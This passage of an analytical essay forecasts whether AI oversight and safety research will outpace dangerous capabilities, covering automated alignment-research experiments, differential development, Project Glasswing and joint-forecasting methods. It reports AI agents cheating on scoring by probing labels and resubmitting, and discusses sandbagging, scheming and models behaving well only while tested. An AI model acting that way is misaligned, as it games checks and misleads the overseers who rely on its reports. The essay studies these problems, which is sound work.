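Checking is much harder when the reviewer has to show that something is absent. A thousand failed attempts to exploit a program don't prove that it has no flaws, and to rule out a backdoor, the reviewer has to check every place where someone could have hidden one. Research can be just as hard to check. In Epoch's automation test, GPT-6 Astra mistook blank answers that it had caused for a finding about other models. A reviewer who saw only the written conclusion could easily have accepted it, and would have had to go back through the experiment to be sure.

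Forecasters should therefore specify what kind of work the AI would oversee. AI that checks code against a complete set of tests may already be good enough to use on systems stronger than itself, while AI that can rule out sabotage in a large program, or judge whether a research result is sound, could arrive years later. A company that relied on a single date for "AI oversight" might find that its AI reviewers could handle the easy cases by then but not the dangerous ones.

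## Will AI speed up safety research before capabilities research, and can the order be changed?

AI that can judge whether a research result is sound would be especially useful in AI research, where AI systems are beginning to do the work. Once they do most of it, they could make every other capability that forecasters track arrive sooner, whether dangerous or protective. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI research would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028, as Lermen reports in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026).

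Lermen describes the feedback with a simple equation,

dC/dt = kC

where C is AI's capability at AI research and k is a constant. Better AI researchers make faster progress, so C grows exponentially. Exponential growth wouldn't be new in itself. The computing power available to AI companies doubles about every seven months, and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight, so the two together already double every 3.7 months. But the people doing the research haven't been getting faster, and AI researchers would. Critics reply that slow experiments, limited data and a shortage of chips could stop growth from becoming explosive. The equation leaves all of these out.

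How AI affects lead time depends on which research it speeds up first. Suppose a safety-relevant capability is three years of research away at today's pace, and a dangerous one is five years away.

| When research becomes ten times faster | Safety-relevant capability arrives | Dangerous capability arrives | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | After 3 years | After 5 years | 2 years |
| Both kinds now | After 0.3 years | After 0.5 years | 0.2 years |
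| Capabilities research now, safety research in two years | After 2.1 years | After 0.5 years | −1.6 years |
| Safety research now, capabilities research in two years | After 0.3 years | After 2.3 years | 2 years |

If AI makes all research ten times faster, the safety-relevant capability still arrives before the dangerous one, but its lead shrinks from two years to about ten weeks. The shorter lead might not matter for research, since ten weeks would then produce as much as two years at today's pace. But companies also need time to test a safeguard, install it and persuade others to adopt it, and those steps may not get any faster. If safety research gets its speedup two years after capabilities research does, the dangerous capability arrives 19 months before the safety-relevant one.

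### Why capabilities research may speed up first

An informal forecast ranks ten areas of AI research, five in safety and five in capabilities, by how soon AI might make each one ten times faster than it is today. The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, then combined the scores in a weighted sum.

| Factor | Which research it favours |
|---|---|
| Clear feedback on whether the work succeeded | Capabilities |
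| More engineering than new insight | Capabilities |
| Plenty of data to learn from | Capabilities |
| Commercial incentive to automate | Capabilities |
| Little harm from scheming, in which AI secretly works towards its own aims | Capabilities |
| Short tasks | Neither |
| Little need for computing power | Safety |

Training efficiency and agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work, came out as the easiest areas to speed up. Alignment theory seemed the hardest, because it depends on insight and its progress is hard to judge. Within safety, the best prospects were tests for dangerous capabilities and AI control, which tries to prevent harm even if a model works against its developers. Both involve a lot of engineering, and companies have some interest in them anyway.

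The one exception among the capabilities areas was better algorithms for pretraining, where researchers have to wait for large and expensive training runs. Suppose that waiting for experiments takes up a share b of a project's time, and that AI makes everything else a times faster. Then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (b + (1 − b) ÷ a)

If b is 30%, the speedup can't exceed 3.3 times, however good the AI is. A tenfold speedup requires b to be below 10%, unless AI also finds ways to learn the same thing from smaller experiments. This limit is the best reason to think that safety research could speed up first, because much of it uses small models and short runs and so benefits more from extra thinking.

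That advantage might not last. Carlsmith points out that if ordinary pretraining produced scheming models, safety researchers would have to experiment with pretraining too, and would need as much computing power as anyone else.

The forecast took about a week to make, and its author is uncertain about both the weights and the scores. It mostly assumes AI will continue to develop along the lines of current language models. It leaves out how easily many agents can share the work, what happens when AI automates only part of it, and whether researchers would move to the areas AI can't do. A new model might speed up all ten areas within a few months of one another, and then their order would matter much less.

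The weighted sum may be a bigger problem than any of the individual numbers, because it lets a good score for engineering make up for a bad score for feedback. If nobody can tell whether a result in alignment theory is right, faster engineering won't help much, so feedback looks more like a bottleneck than one factor among seven. Treating it as a bottleneck would probably put alignment theory even further behind, but would make less difference to safety work that has good tests.

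### Who can check alignment research?

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" work, a single measurement shows whether it succeeded, such as how well a model predicts text.
- In normal science, researchers also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what to try next. They can test their interpretations with more experiments.
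- In conceptual research, they have no experiment or proof to settle the question, so they can only think and argue about it.

Capabilities research is mostly normal science and work to improve a measurable score. A lot of alignment research is too, such as testing whether a new oversight method works. But some alignment research is conceptual, such as deciding which threats to prepare for or judging whether an overall argument that a system is safe holds up. People have a good record of judging work in physics and biology, and a much worse one in philosophy and in predicting the future.

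Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research. Companies that want AI to cure diseases or design products also have to find out whether its ideas are good, and their methods should carry over to alignment research. Automated researchers could then run many experiments on oversight, which would help people check the conceptual work. But if AI automates AI research long before it automates biology, the methods developed for biology could arrive too late.

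A lot depends on how much conceptual work people must do before they can build a safe AI researcher. Carlsmith thinks developers can probably build one as good as the top human experts without major conceptual advances. If he's wrong, and people can't make those advances unaided, the plan is circular, because developers would need the AI's help to make the advances required to build it.

Carlsmith also expects that any AI capable of escaping human control could do alignment research at the level of top experts. The ability to do the research would then arrive before the danger or along with it. But a forecast of capabilities alone could be falsely reassuring, because the AI might deliberately hold back its best work or learn to write what its evaluators like to read. It might also do its best and produce good ideas that nobody can tell apart from the bad ones. A forecast of useful alignment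 research therefore has to cover the AI's propensities and the quality of human checking as well as its capabilities.

Lermen is more pessimistic, partly because people would have so much work to check. If 10,000 agents each produce 1,000 tokens a second, they write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time can read about 100 million words a day. Capabilities research would have this problem too, but there a benchmark score can often replace a lot of reading.

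He also argues that capability scores are harder to fake than alignment scores. A model that can't do advanced maths can't get a high score on a fair maths test, but a misaligned model that recognizes a test can behave well until it is over. As models get better at recognizing tests, a rising alignment score becomes weaker evidence of success, yet an automated researcher would be trying to raise that score. This seems the most serious reason to expect safety research to lag, because more data and better engineering don't fix it.

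### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tried automating alignment research on problems that do have a number to raise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and both had to say which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The measure of success was

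performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

where the best score is what the student achieves when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the best score is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Each agent worked separately, chose its own experiments and posted its findings on a shared forum. They did better when people gave each a different broad direction, because otherwise they ended up trying similar ideas.

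The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' ability, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on that particular test. Some agents also cheated, for example by changing the answer to a single question and using the change in score to work out the correct label. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

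The best method also worked on maths and programming problems, which is good evidence that the agents had found something real. A second method worked on maths but not on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough.

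A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered more of the problems that developers face. It tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and helping with harmful requests, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and checked the score.

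The score combined three to five tests for each problem, using an average that falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The result was lowest for sycophancy and highest for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), with deception at 82%. In all ten cases the model also improved on a test the agents had never seen.

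For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for the same tests. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This is unsurprising, because the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts with feedback, while the researchers submitted only a handful of ideas per problem and couldn't try them out first. Price is a more useful comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, before the cost of training, against $150 for a researcher.

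The agents did no better when they started from a human idea. People contributed mainly by choosing the problems and the tests.

In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is an encouraging sign that each generation of models can help align the next. However, the score came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on, and it covered only the ten problems.

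The agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts the team checked, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues say these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low figure may not hold for agents that try harder.

These experiments are strong evidence that AI can already do alignment research where a good test exists. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI will speed up safety research before capabilities research, because neither team gave the agents a comparable capabilities problem. We don't know whether the agents would have made even faster progress on one. The results fit both the weighted forecast, in which feedback matters a great deal, and Carlsmith's view that the experimental part of alignment research isn't especially hard to automate.

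Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't game. If designing tests takes a fifth of a project's time and AI can't speed it up, the project can't go more than five times faster. Some tests will also be slow to run. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability even if it never stops improving.

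### Developing protective capabilities first

Differential development means deliberately speeding up protective capabilities relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea for technology in general in 2002. It aims to change the order in which technologies arrive, so its supporters needn't think that anyone can stop a dangerous technology forever.

The best time to change the order depends on how the extra resources needed to build a safe system, rather than one that merely works, vary over time. This extra requirement is sometimes called a safety tax. One argument is that the tax needed to avoid an existential catastrophe is low for the first AI systems that are about as clever as people, because they would struggle to gain power of their own or run a secret AI laboratory. It may be low again much later, when researchers understand how to build safe minds from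 the start. The tax would peak in between, when AI is moderately better than people.

That middle period is also when one field of research could get furthest ahead of another, because all research still moves at roughly human speed before it, and AI can probably do every kind of research well after it. Safety research might get ahead, but the clearer measurements in capabilities research make that less likely. This argument isn't based on data, and it applies only to existential catastrophes. A far less severe cyberattack could happen much earlier. Still, if the argument is roughly right, a year's lead for safety research would be worth more in that middle period than it is now.

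Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a way to change the order by law. Many plans for an international AI project would give it control over all the most advanced AI. Forethought, which studies how society could prepare for advanced AI, would restrict only training runs that are above a certain size and meant to produce AI that can automate machine-learning research, design chips or create something like an engineered pathogen. It singles out AI research because it thinks the feedback from automating that research would leave people too little time to respond to everything else.

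Governments would meanwhile encourage AI that helps people cope with rapid change, such as AI for forecasting, policy analysis or negotiating treaties. They could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy a system that meets a certain standard. Forethought thinks inspectors could enforce the rule, because companies could still make money from most kinds of AI and only a few can afford runs above the threshold.

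Strong transfer makes this difficult. Training a model on office tasks also improved its software engineering, and training a model to write careful policy analysis might also make it a better research engineer. Filtering data can remove the facts about a virus, but the skills behind AI research are mostly programming, planning and checking one's work, which a model can learn from almost any training data. Forethought accepts that someone might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with a little extra training, but with enough transfer, the permitted model might already have the prohibited capabilities without it.

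A rule against building AI that can do machine-learning research would also prohibit automated alignment researchers, because they do the same kind of work. The agents in Anthropic's experiments, for example, proposed training methods, ran them and interpreted the results. Regulators could make an exception for safety work, but the capability would then exist, and they would have to control how people use it.

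### Early access for defenders

Even if a developer can't separate a protective skill from a dangerous one, it can choose who uses the model first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, to give defenders time before similar models spread. The project began on 7 April 2026 with eleven large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop.

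In May, the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that several of them were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. By October, Anthropic was claiming at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds for April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That total comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks it is too low.

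Public records also show a large increase. Before Mythos Preview, Epoch AI's count of serious flaws had never exceeded about 490 in a month. It reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

Better models are almost certainly part of the explanation, but Epoch AI notes that people may also have become more interested in looking for bugs. OpenAI ran its own effort to secure important software in the same months, and Anthropic's free credits paid for a lot of extra searching. Nobody has compared similar organizations with and without early access, which would be the obvious way to measure the effect of the access itself.

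The most sceptical count is in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck could attribute to Anthropic only 442 of the 93,450 flaws published in 2026 up to early November, or about 0.5%. This probably understates what the project found, because a partner that uses the model to find a flaw in its own product need not credit Anthropic. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but we would also expect few attacks if defenders fixed the flaws in time.

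Its figures on repairs are harder to dismiss. Anthropic keeps a public list of what its model has found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Between 8 September and 2 November the list grew by almost 12,000 findings, to 37,966, but only 15 more fixes were added, for a total of 217. The true number of fixes is probably higher, since VulnCheck traced twice as many published flaws to Anthropic as the list marks as fixed. Four-fifths of the findings also weren't public yet. Even so, the list shows that problems are being found much faster than they are being fixed.

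Anthropic had expected this. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, and the maintainers had patched 75. One of the main reasons it gave for the low number was that the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before it is made public had barely begun. By November that period had ended for those flaws. The other main reason was that the maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked the company to slow down. Once someone had confirmed and reported a serious flaw, patching it took two weeks on average.

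Reports also vary in quality. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 findings as not vulnerabilities and rated six others as minor.

Organizations that fix their own code have done much better. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that companies using a less capable public model to scan their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

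So early access gave defenders an advantage, but a smaller one than you'd expect from the number of flaws found. AI made the search for flaws much faster, but people still had to do the repairs. This matches the formula for research speedup, in which the part that AI can't help with soon takes up most of the time. A forecaster who assumed that software became safer on the date of Mythos Preview would have been wrong about most open-source projects.

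The advantage over attackers is also temporary. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview within weeks, although attackers would still have had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. In October Anthropic expanded a second programme, for vetted security professionals, to three levels of access, and moved Glasswing's members to the level with the fewest safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models refuse most cyber work, but vetted teams can apply for a version that refuses less.

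Anthropic tested the levels with Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from a cyber benchmark. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task on the first prompt. They blocked 46 at the level for purely defensive work and none at the level for teams with permission to attack systems. At that last level the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards, The Hacker News reports. The underlying model was the same each time, so a developer can give different people very different capabilities without training the skill out of the model. The test doesn't show how well the safeguards resist determined attempts to get round them, or whether a criminal could pass the vetting.

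### A head start for safety research

In the same way, a company with a new model could let its safety researchers use it for a month before anyone used it for capabilities research. If the model makes research ten times faster, they could do ten months of safety work at today's pace in that month. In the earlier example where both kinds of research speed up together, this head start would increase the lead over the dangerous capability from about ten weeks to fourteen.

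Four extra weeks is a modest gain, and to get it the company would fall a month behind its competitors. The dangerous capability might also arrive no later if another company developed it first. An agreement among the leading developers would solve both problems, but might be hard to get. A company acting alone could more easily promise a fixed share of its computing power to automated safety research, which would slow its other work without stopping it.

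Spending can also ease the conditions that hold safety research back. According to the weighted forecast, safety research lags furthest behind in feedback, so the most useful investment may be in better tests. For example, researchers can train a model with a hidden flaw and see which methods find it. They can also prepare detailed research proposals now, so that agents need less insight, and publish their failed experiments for future models to learn from. Some of this will also help capabilities research, though a test for a hidden flaw probably helps it less than a general tool for running experiments does.

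Project Glasswing is a warning against spending only on the step that AI has already made cheap. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations, but the bottleneck turned out to be the people who had to deal with the findings. Automated alignment research could have a similar bottleneck, because at $4 an hour, a company can easily afford more agents than it has people to design the tests and check the results.

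## How is a joint forecast built, and does it predict better?

A company deciding whether its safety researchers need a head start has to estimate how long oversight assistance will be available before a dangerous capability arrives, and how likely the dangerous capability is to come first. Forecasters have four main ways to make these estimates, but none has a tested record of predicting which capability arrives first.

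| Method | What the forecaster supplies | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared index | One trend, and a threshold for each capability | A capability pulls away from the index |
| Copula | A separate forecast for each capability, and a correlation between them | The correlation is a guess |
| Causal network or simulation | The factors that matter, the links between them and a number for every link | A few uncertain numbers decide the answer |
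| Conditional questions | The chance of one capability if another arrives, and if it doesn't | The answers contradict one another, or the condition never comes true |

### One index, several thresholds

The simplest method treats every capability as a threshold on one general scale, such as the ECI. If oversight assistance arrives when the best model scores K_O, the dangerous capability arrives at K_D, and the best score rises by v points a year, the lead time in years is

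L = (K_D − K_O) ÷ v

The best score in November 2026 was 174, and it has been rising by 14 points a year. Suppose that oversight assistance requires a score of 181 and the dangerous capability requires 188. Nobody knows the real thresholds, so suppose each estimate has a standard deviation of 7 points and the two errors are independent. The gap between the thresholds then averages 7 points, with a standard deviation of √(7² + 7²), or 9.9. The chance that oversight assistance comes first is Φ(7 ÷ 9.9), or 76%.

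The growth rate doesn't appear in that last calculation, so doubling it halves the lead time but leaves the order alone.

| | 14 points a year | 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for oversight assistance | 6 months | 3 months |
| Average wait for the dangerous capability | 12 months | 6 months |
| Average lead time | 6 months | 3 months |
| Oversight comes first | 76% | 76% |
| Oversight leads by over six months | 50% | 24% |
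| Dangerous capability leads by over six months | 8% | 2% |

The faster rate may already apply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Forecasters might also notice a doubling too late to use it. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a statistical test usually took two to three months to detect a doubling, about as long as the whole average lead at the faster rate. The test also gave a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulated histories with no speedup.

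The starting score affects the dates but not the lead. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to earlier models, gives 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to just over 174, so the actual best score is at the top of the range. If progress falls back to the trend, both capabilities will arrive about five months later than in the table.

The assumptions about the thresholds matter more. If a score of 181 turns out to mean less practical skill than forecasters thought, both thresholds are probably too low. A correlation of 0.5 between the two errors raises the chance that oversight comes first to 84%. But the example gives oversight assistance a 16% chance of having arrived already. A forecaster who is sure that neither capability is here yet should rule out thresholds below 174, which lowers the chance that oversight comes first to 73%.

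It can be hard to tell whether oversight or a dangerous capability came first. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated evaluators who had to drop the hardest tasks because they couldn't afford to run them. Those who combined the remaining results into a weighted score, as many evaluations do, noticed late or never that a model had crossed a danger threshold. Those who instead estimated how success falls as tasks get longer, as METR does, avoided the delay even with much smaller budgets. A company that tests oversight thoroughly but tests dangerous skills on a small budget could therefore wrongly believe that oversight came first.

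### When one capability leaves the index

Suppose the dangerous capability in the example gets seven months ahead of the general index, about as far as Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skill was ahead of its own trend. The index rises 14 points a year, so the capability arrives when the index is near 180 instead of 188. On average, oversight then arrives one month after the capability instead of six months before it, and the chance that oversight comes first falls from 76% to 45%. A forecaster who gives such a jump a 30% chance should put the overall chance that oversight comes first at 67%.

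The two capabilities can also advance at different rates. If the rate of progress towards the dangerous capability doubled while the rate for oversight assistance stayed the same, the average wait for each would be six months, and either would be equally likely to come first. So the finding that speed doesn't affect order depends on both capabilities following the same index.

A change in training methods could break that link. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated general progress over the next year, because reasoning models were about to arrive. That error alone would have moved every date in the same direction. But if the new methods improve skills that are easy to check, such as writing exploits, more than they improve judgement about research, the thresholds themselves will be wrong, and we can't use older models to estimate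 by how much.

### A backtest of six methods

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether a shared index improves forecasts. It compares six ways to predict benchmark scores. Two predict a model's score directly from its release date or training compute. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, either the first principal component of other benchmarks or the Chatbot Arena rating, and then convert it to a score using an S-curve.

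To test the methods, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups and predicted each later group's scores from those of the groups before it. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of their time.

| Route to the score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
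| Through the first principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

When release date was the input, forecasting through the principal component cut the error by about a third. But the worst of the six methods also relied on a shared measure, so using one doesn't always help. Part of the gain may come from more data rather than a common ability, because the direct methods learned only from the few models that were the best of their time, while the indirect ones used every model to fit the S-curve. Some test periods were as short as two months.

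More importantly for joint forecasting, Pimpale and colleagues scored each benchmark separately. They didn't check whether the errors on different benchmarks were correlated, or whether the method got the order right.

They also published forecasts for January 2026, using release date and the Chatbot Arena rating because both are public for most leading models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 survey respondents for the same benchmarks.

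| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where experts score 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Neither set of forecasts is clearly better. The survey was much closer on RE-Bench and slightly worse on the other two benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they had fitted their curves mostly to models from before reasoning training. But one of their forecasts was too high and two were too low, so a mistake about the overall speed of progress can't explain all three errors. Many survey respondents also forecast too low a score on Cybench, partly because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

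The forecasts also implied that models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, before matching experts on RE-Bench around December. In fact, models matched the experts first, at least on the five RE-Bench tasks that have results. But the SWE-bench date assumed the best available tools and prompts, while the RE-Bench date assumed a basic set-up. With a basic set-up, the SWE-bench forecast was January 2028, which puts the two in the right order. Dates from different forecasts are comparable only if they assume the same effort to get the best out of a model.

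### Joining separate forecasts

A forecaster may already have good separate forecasts and not want to replace them with thresholds on an index. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them:

P(O ≤ o and D ≤ d) = C(F_O(o), F_D(d))

Here F_O(o) is the chance that oversight arrives by date o, F_D(d) is the chance that the dangerous capability arrives by date d, and C is the copula. The most common kind of copula uses the normal distribution. The forecaster draws two correlated normal numbers by computer, converts each to a percentile, and looks up the date at that percentile in the corresponding forecast. After thousands of draws, the forecaster counts how often each capability came first.

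This works for distributions of any shape, which is useful because AI forecasts are often lopsided. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland's forecast for when AI will fully automate coding is too lopsided to fit a bell curve, with a 10% chance by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's rating of its models' cyber risk would rise from low to medium during 2025, and a 30% chance that its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. Respondents were not asked how likely it was that both ratings would rise, but that probability can be estimated with a normal copula.

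| Outcome | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both ratings rise | 18% | 25% |
| Only the cyber rating rises | 42% | 35% |
| Only the other rating rises | 12% | 5% |
| Neither rises | 28% | 35% |

The method's weakness is that someone has to choose the correlation, and it can't be taken from correlations between benchmark scores. A forecaster can ask experts, but few people have an intuitive sense of how a correlation of 0.4 differs from one of 0.7.

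A single correlation may also be too little to describe how two capabilities are linked. They could be closely linked if they come early, because automated research has brought both forward, and only loosely linked if they come late, because each has run into its own problems. The normal copula treats early and late dates alike, and it weakens the link at the extremes. With a correlation of 0.5, if each capability has a 10% chance of arriving within a year and one of them does, the other has a 32% chance. If each has a 1% chance, the arrival of one raises the chance of the other to only 13%. We would expect a sudden speedup to make both capabilities arrive unusually early, so the normal copula could badly underestimate the risk of that happening. Other copulas allow a stronger link at the extremes, but there is hardly any data to choose between them.

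### Networks and simulations

Instead of specifying the correlation directly, a forecaster can explain it with a causal network. The forecaster draws an arrow from each factor to the factors it affects, then estimates each factor given those that point to it. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (MTAIR), a project by Clarke and colleagues, maps 26 factors that affect the chance of an existential catastrophe, each with its own set of smaller factors. If all 26 were yes-or-no questions, a complete joint forecast would need about 67 million probabilities (2²⁶ − 1). If no factor depended directly on more than two others, 104 would be enough.

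The forecaster avoids this work by leaving out arrows, and every missing arrow is a claim that one factor has no direct effect on another. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, calls the method relatively fragile because the numbers are useful only if the diagram is right. But a network is the most natural of these methods for predicting the effect of a policy, such as a cap on computing power, because the forecaster can change one factor and follow the effects along the arrows.

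Convergence Analysis also describes a project by Kilian and colleagues that used 14 factors, which can combine into more than 15 million scenarios. They surveyed experts about each factor and used a computer to find the four scenarios that best fitted clusters of answers. This makes the problem manageable, but the quality of the scenarios depends on the quality of the experts' forecasts.

Simulations add time and feedback. In Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, investment and better algorithms let developers train more capable AI, which does more of the research and so speeds up the next round. The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model works similarly. One of its milestones is an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. Later milestones include AI that can replace the company's researchers and AI that beats top experts at almost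 everything.

Each simulated run gives a date for every milestone, so a large set of runs is a joint forecast. The dates also move together when the inputs change. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his median for the expert-beating AI moved by a similar amount.

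But a simulation can look much more precise than it is. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and 8 in its own. One of the 33 controls whether the length of task that AI can do grows faster than exponentially, and changing it alone could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement for automated coding, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The second has a simple version. If programmers now work U times as fast with AI, automated coding corresponds to a speedup of U*, and the quantity U − 1 doubles every d months, then

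months until automated coding = d × log₂((U* − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

With Kokotajlo's estimates of 2 for U, 20 for U* and five months for d, this gives 21 months, or May 2028. If d is 3.5 months, about what surveys of Anthropic's staff imply, it gives November 2027. Lifland and colleagues found that all three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates and took this as mildly encouraging. The agreement is no more than mildly encouraging because the rest of the model was the same each time.

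Less than three months later, METR attributed about 80% of the current speedup at Anthropic to AI, and Lifland and colleagues worked out that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, a speedup that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They then kept only the simulated runs that matched it. In those runs, the median date for AI that can replace a company's researchers is February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match a speedup of 1.2 times in May.

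One new measurement revised every later milestone at once, which is an advantage of a joint model. However, more than 96% of the runs were wrong about the present, so the model itself may be wrong, and the few remaining runs may match the measurement by accident. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. They therefore also used several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One was a newer toy model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own software progress without needing more chips.

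How accurate the same group's forecasts look depends on the measure and the month. Its scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In August 2026 the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and in November it judged that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

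### Asking conditional questions

Researchers can also build a joint forecast by asking people for it directly. The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional trees for this. Experts suggest early events that would change their minds about a distant outcome. Forecasters then estimate the chance of each event, and the chance of the outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't. An event near the root of the tree is worth watching if it is reasonably likely and would change the probability of the outcome a lot.

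In the earlier case, AI sabotage that people miss and AI that reliably detects sabotage each have a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. A forecaster might give detection a 70% chance if the sabotage capability arrives and 30% if it doesn't. The chance that the sabotage capability arrives without detection is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.7), or 15%, compared with 25% if the two were independent.

The answers have to agree with the separate forecasts:

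P(O) = P(O if D) × P(D) + P(O if not D) × P(not D)

The forecaster's answers pass, because 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. Answers of 80% and 40% would have failed, because they imply a 68% chance of detection and the forecaster's own estimate was 50%. The check is quick, and failing it shows the forecaster that at least one of their numbers needs to change.

People can easily misread a conditional question. The answer to "How likely is detection if the sabotage capability arrives?" should reflect everything the arrival implies, including that AI progress had probably been fast. Some people will instead imagine that only the sabotage capability is different, and give a lower probability. Conditional forecasts are also slow to test. If each condition has a 10% chance of being met, about nine in ten forecasts that depend on one will never be scored.

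The people answering may not forecast well, either. Convergence Analysis reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament about AI. In a later tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and people with excellent forecasting records argued for months about extinction risk from AI without agreeing. A tree can at least show where they disagree, because two people might accept the same conditional probabilities and differ only about whether an event will happen next year.

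### An audit of the evidence

All four methods need data on several things at once, and there is surprisingly little of it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven systems, all closed, had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, which leaves forecasters seven data points for linking compute to the ability to do long tasks. Costa found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems and no time horizon for any of the 35 open ones.

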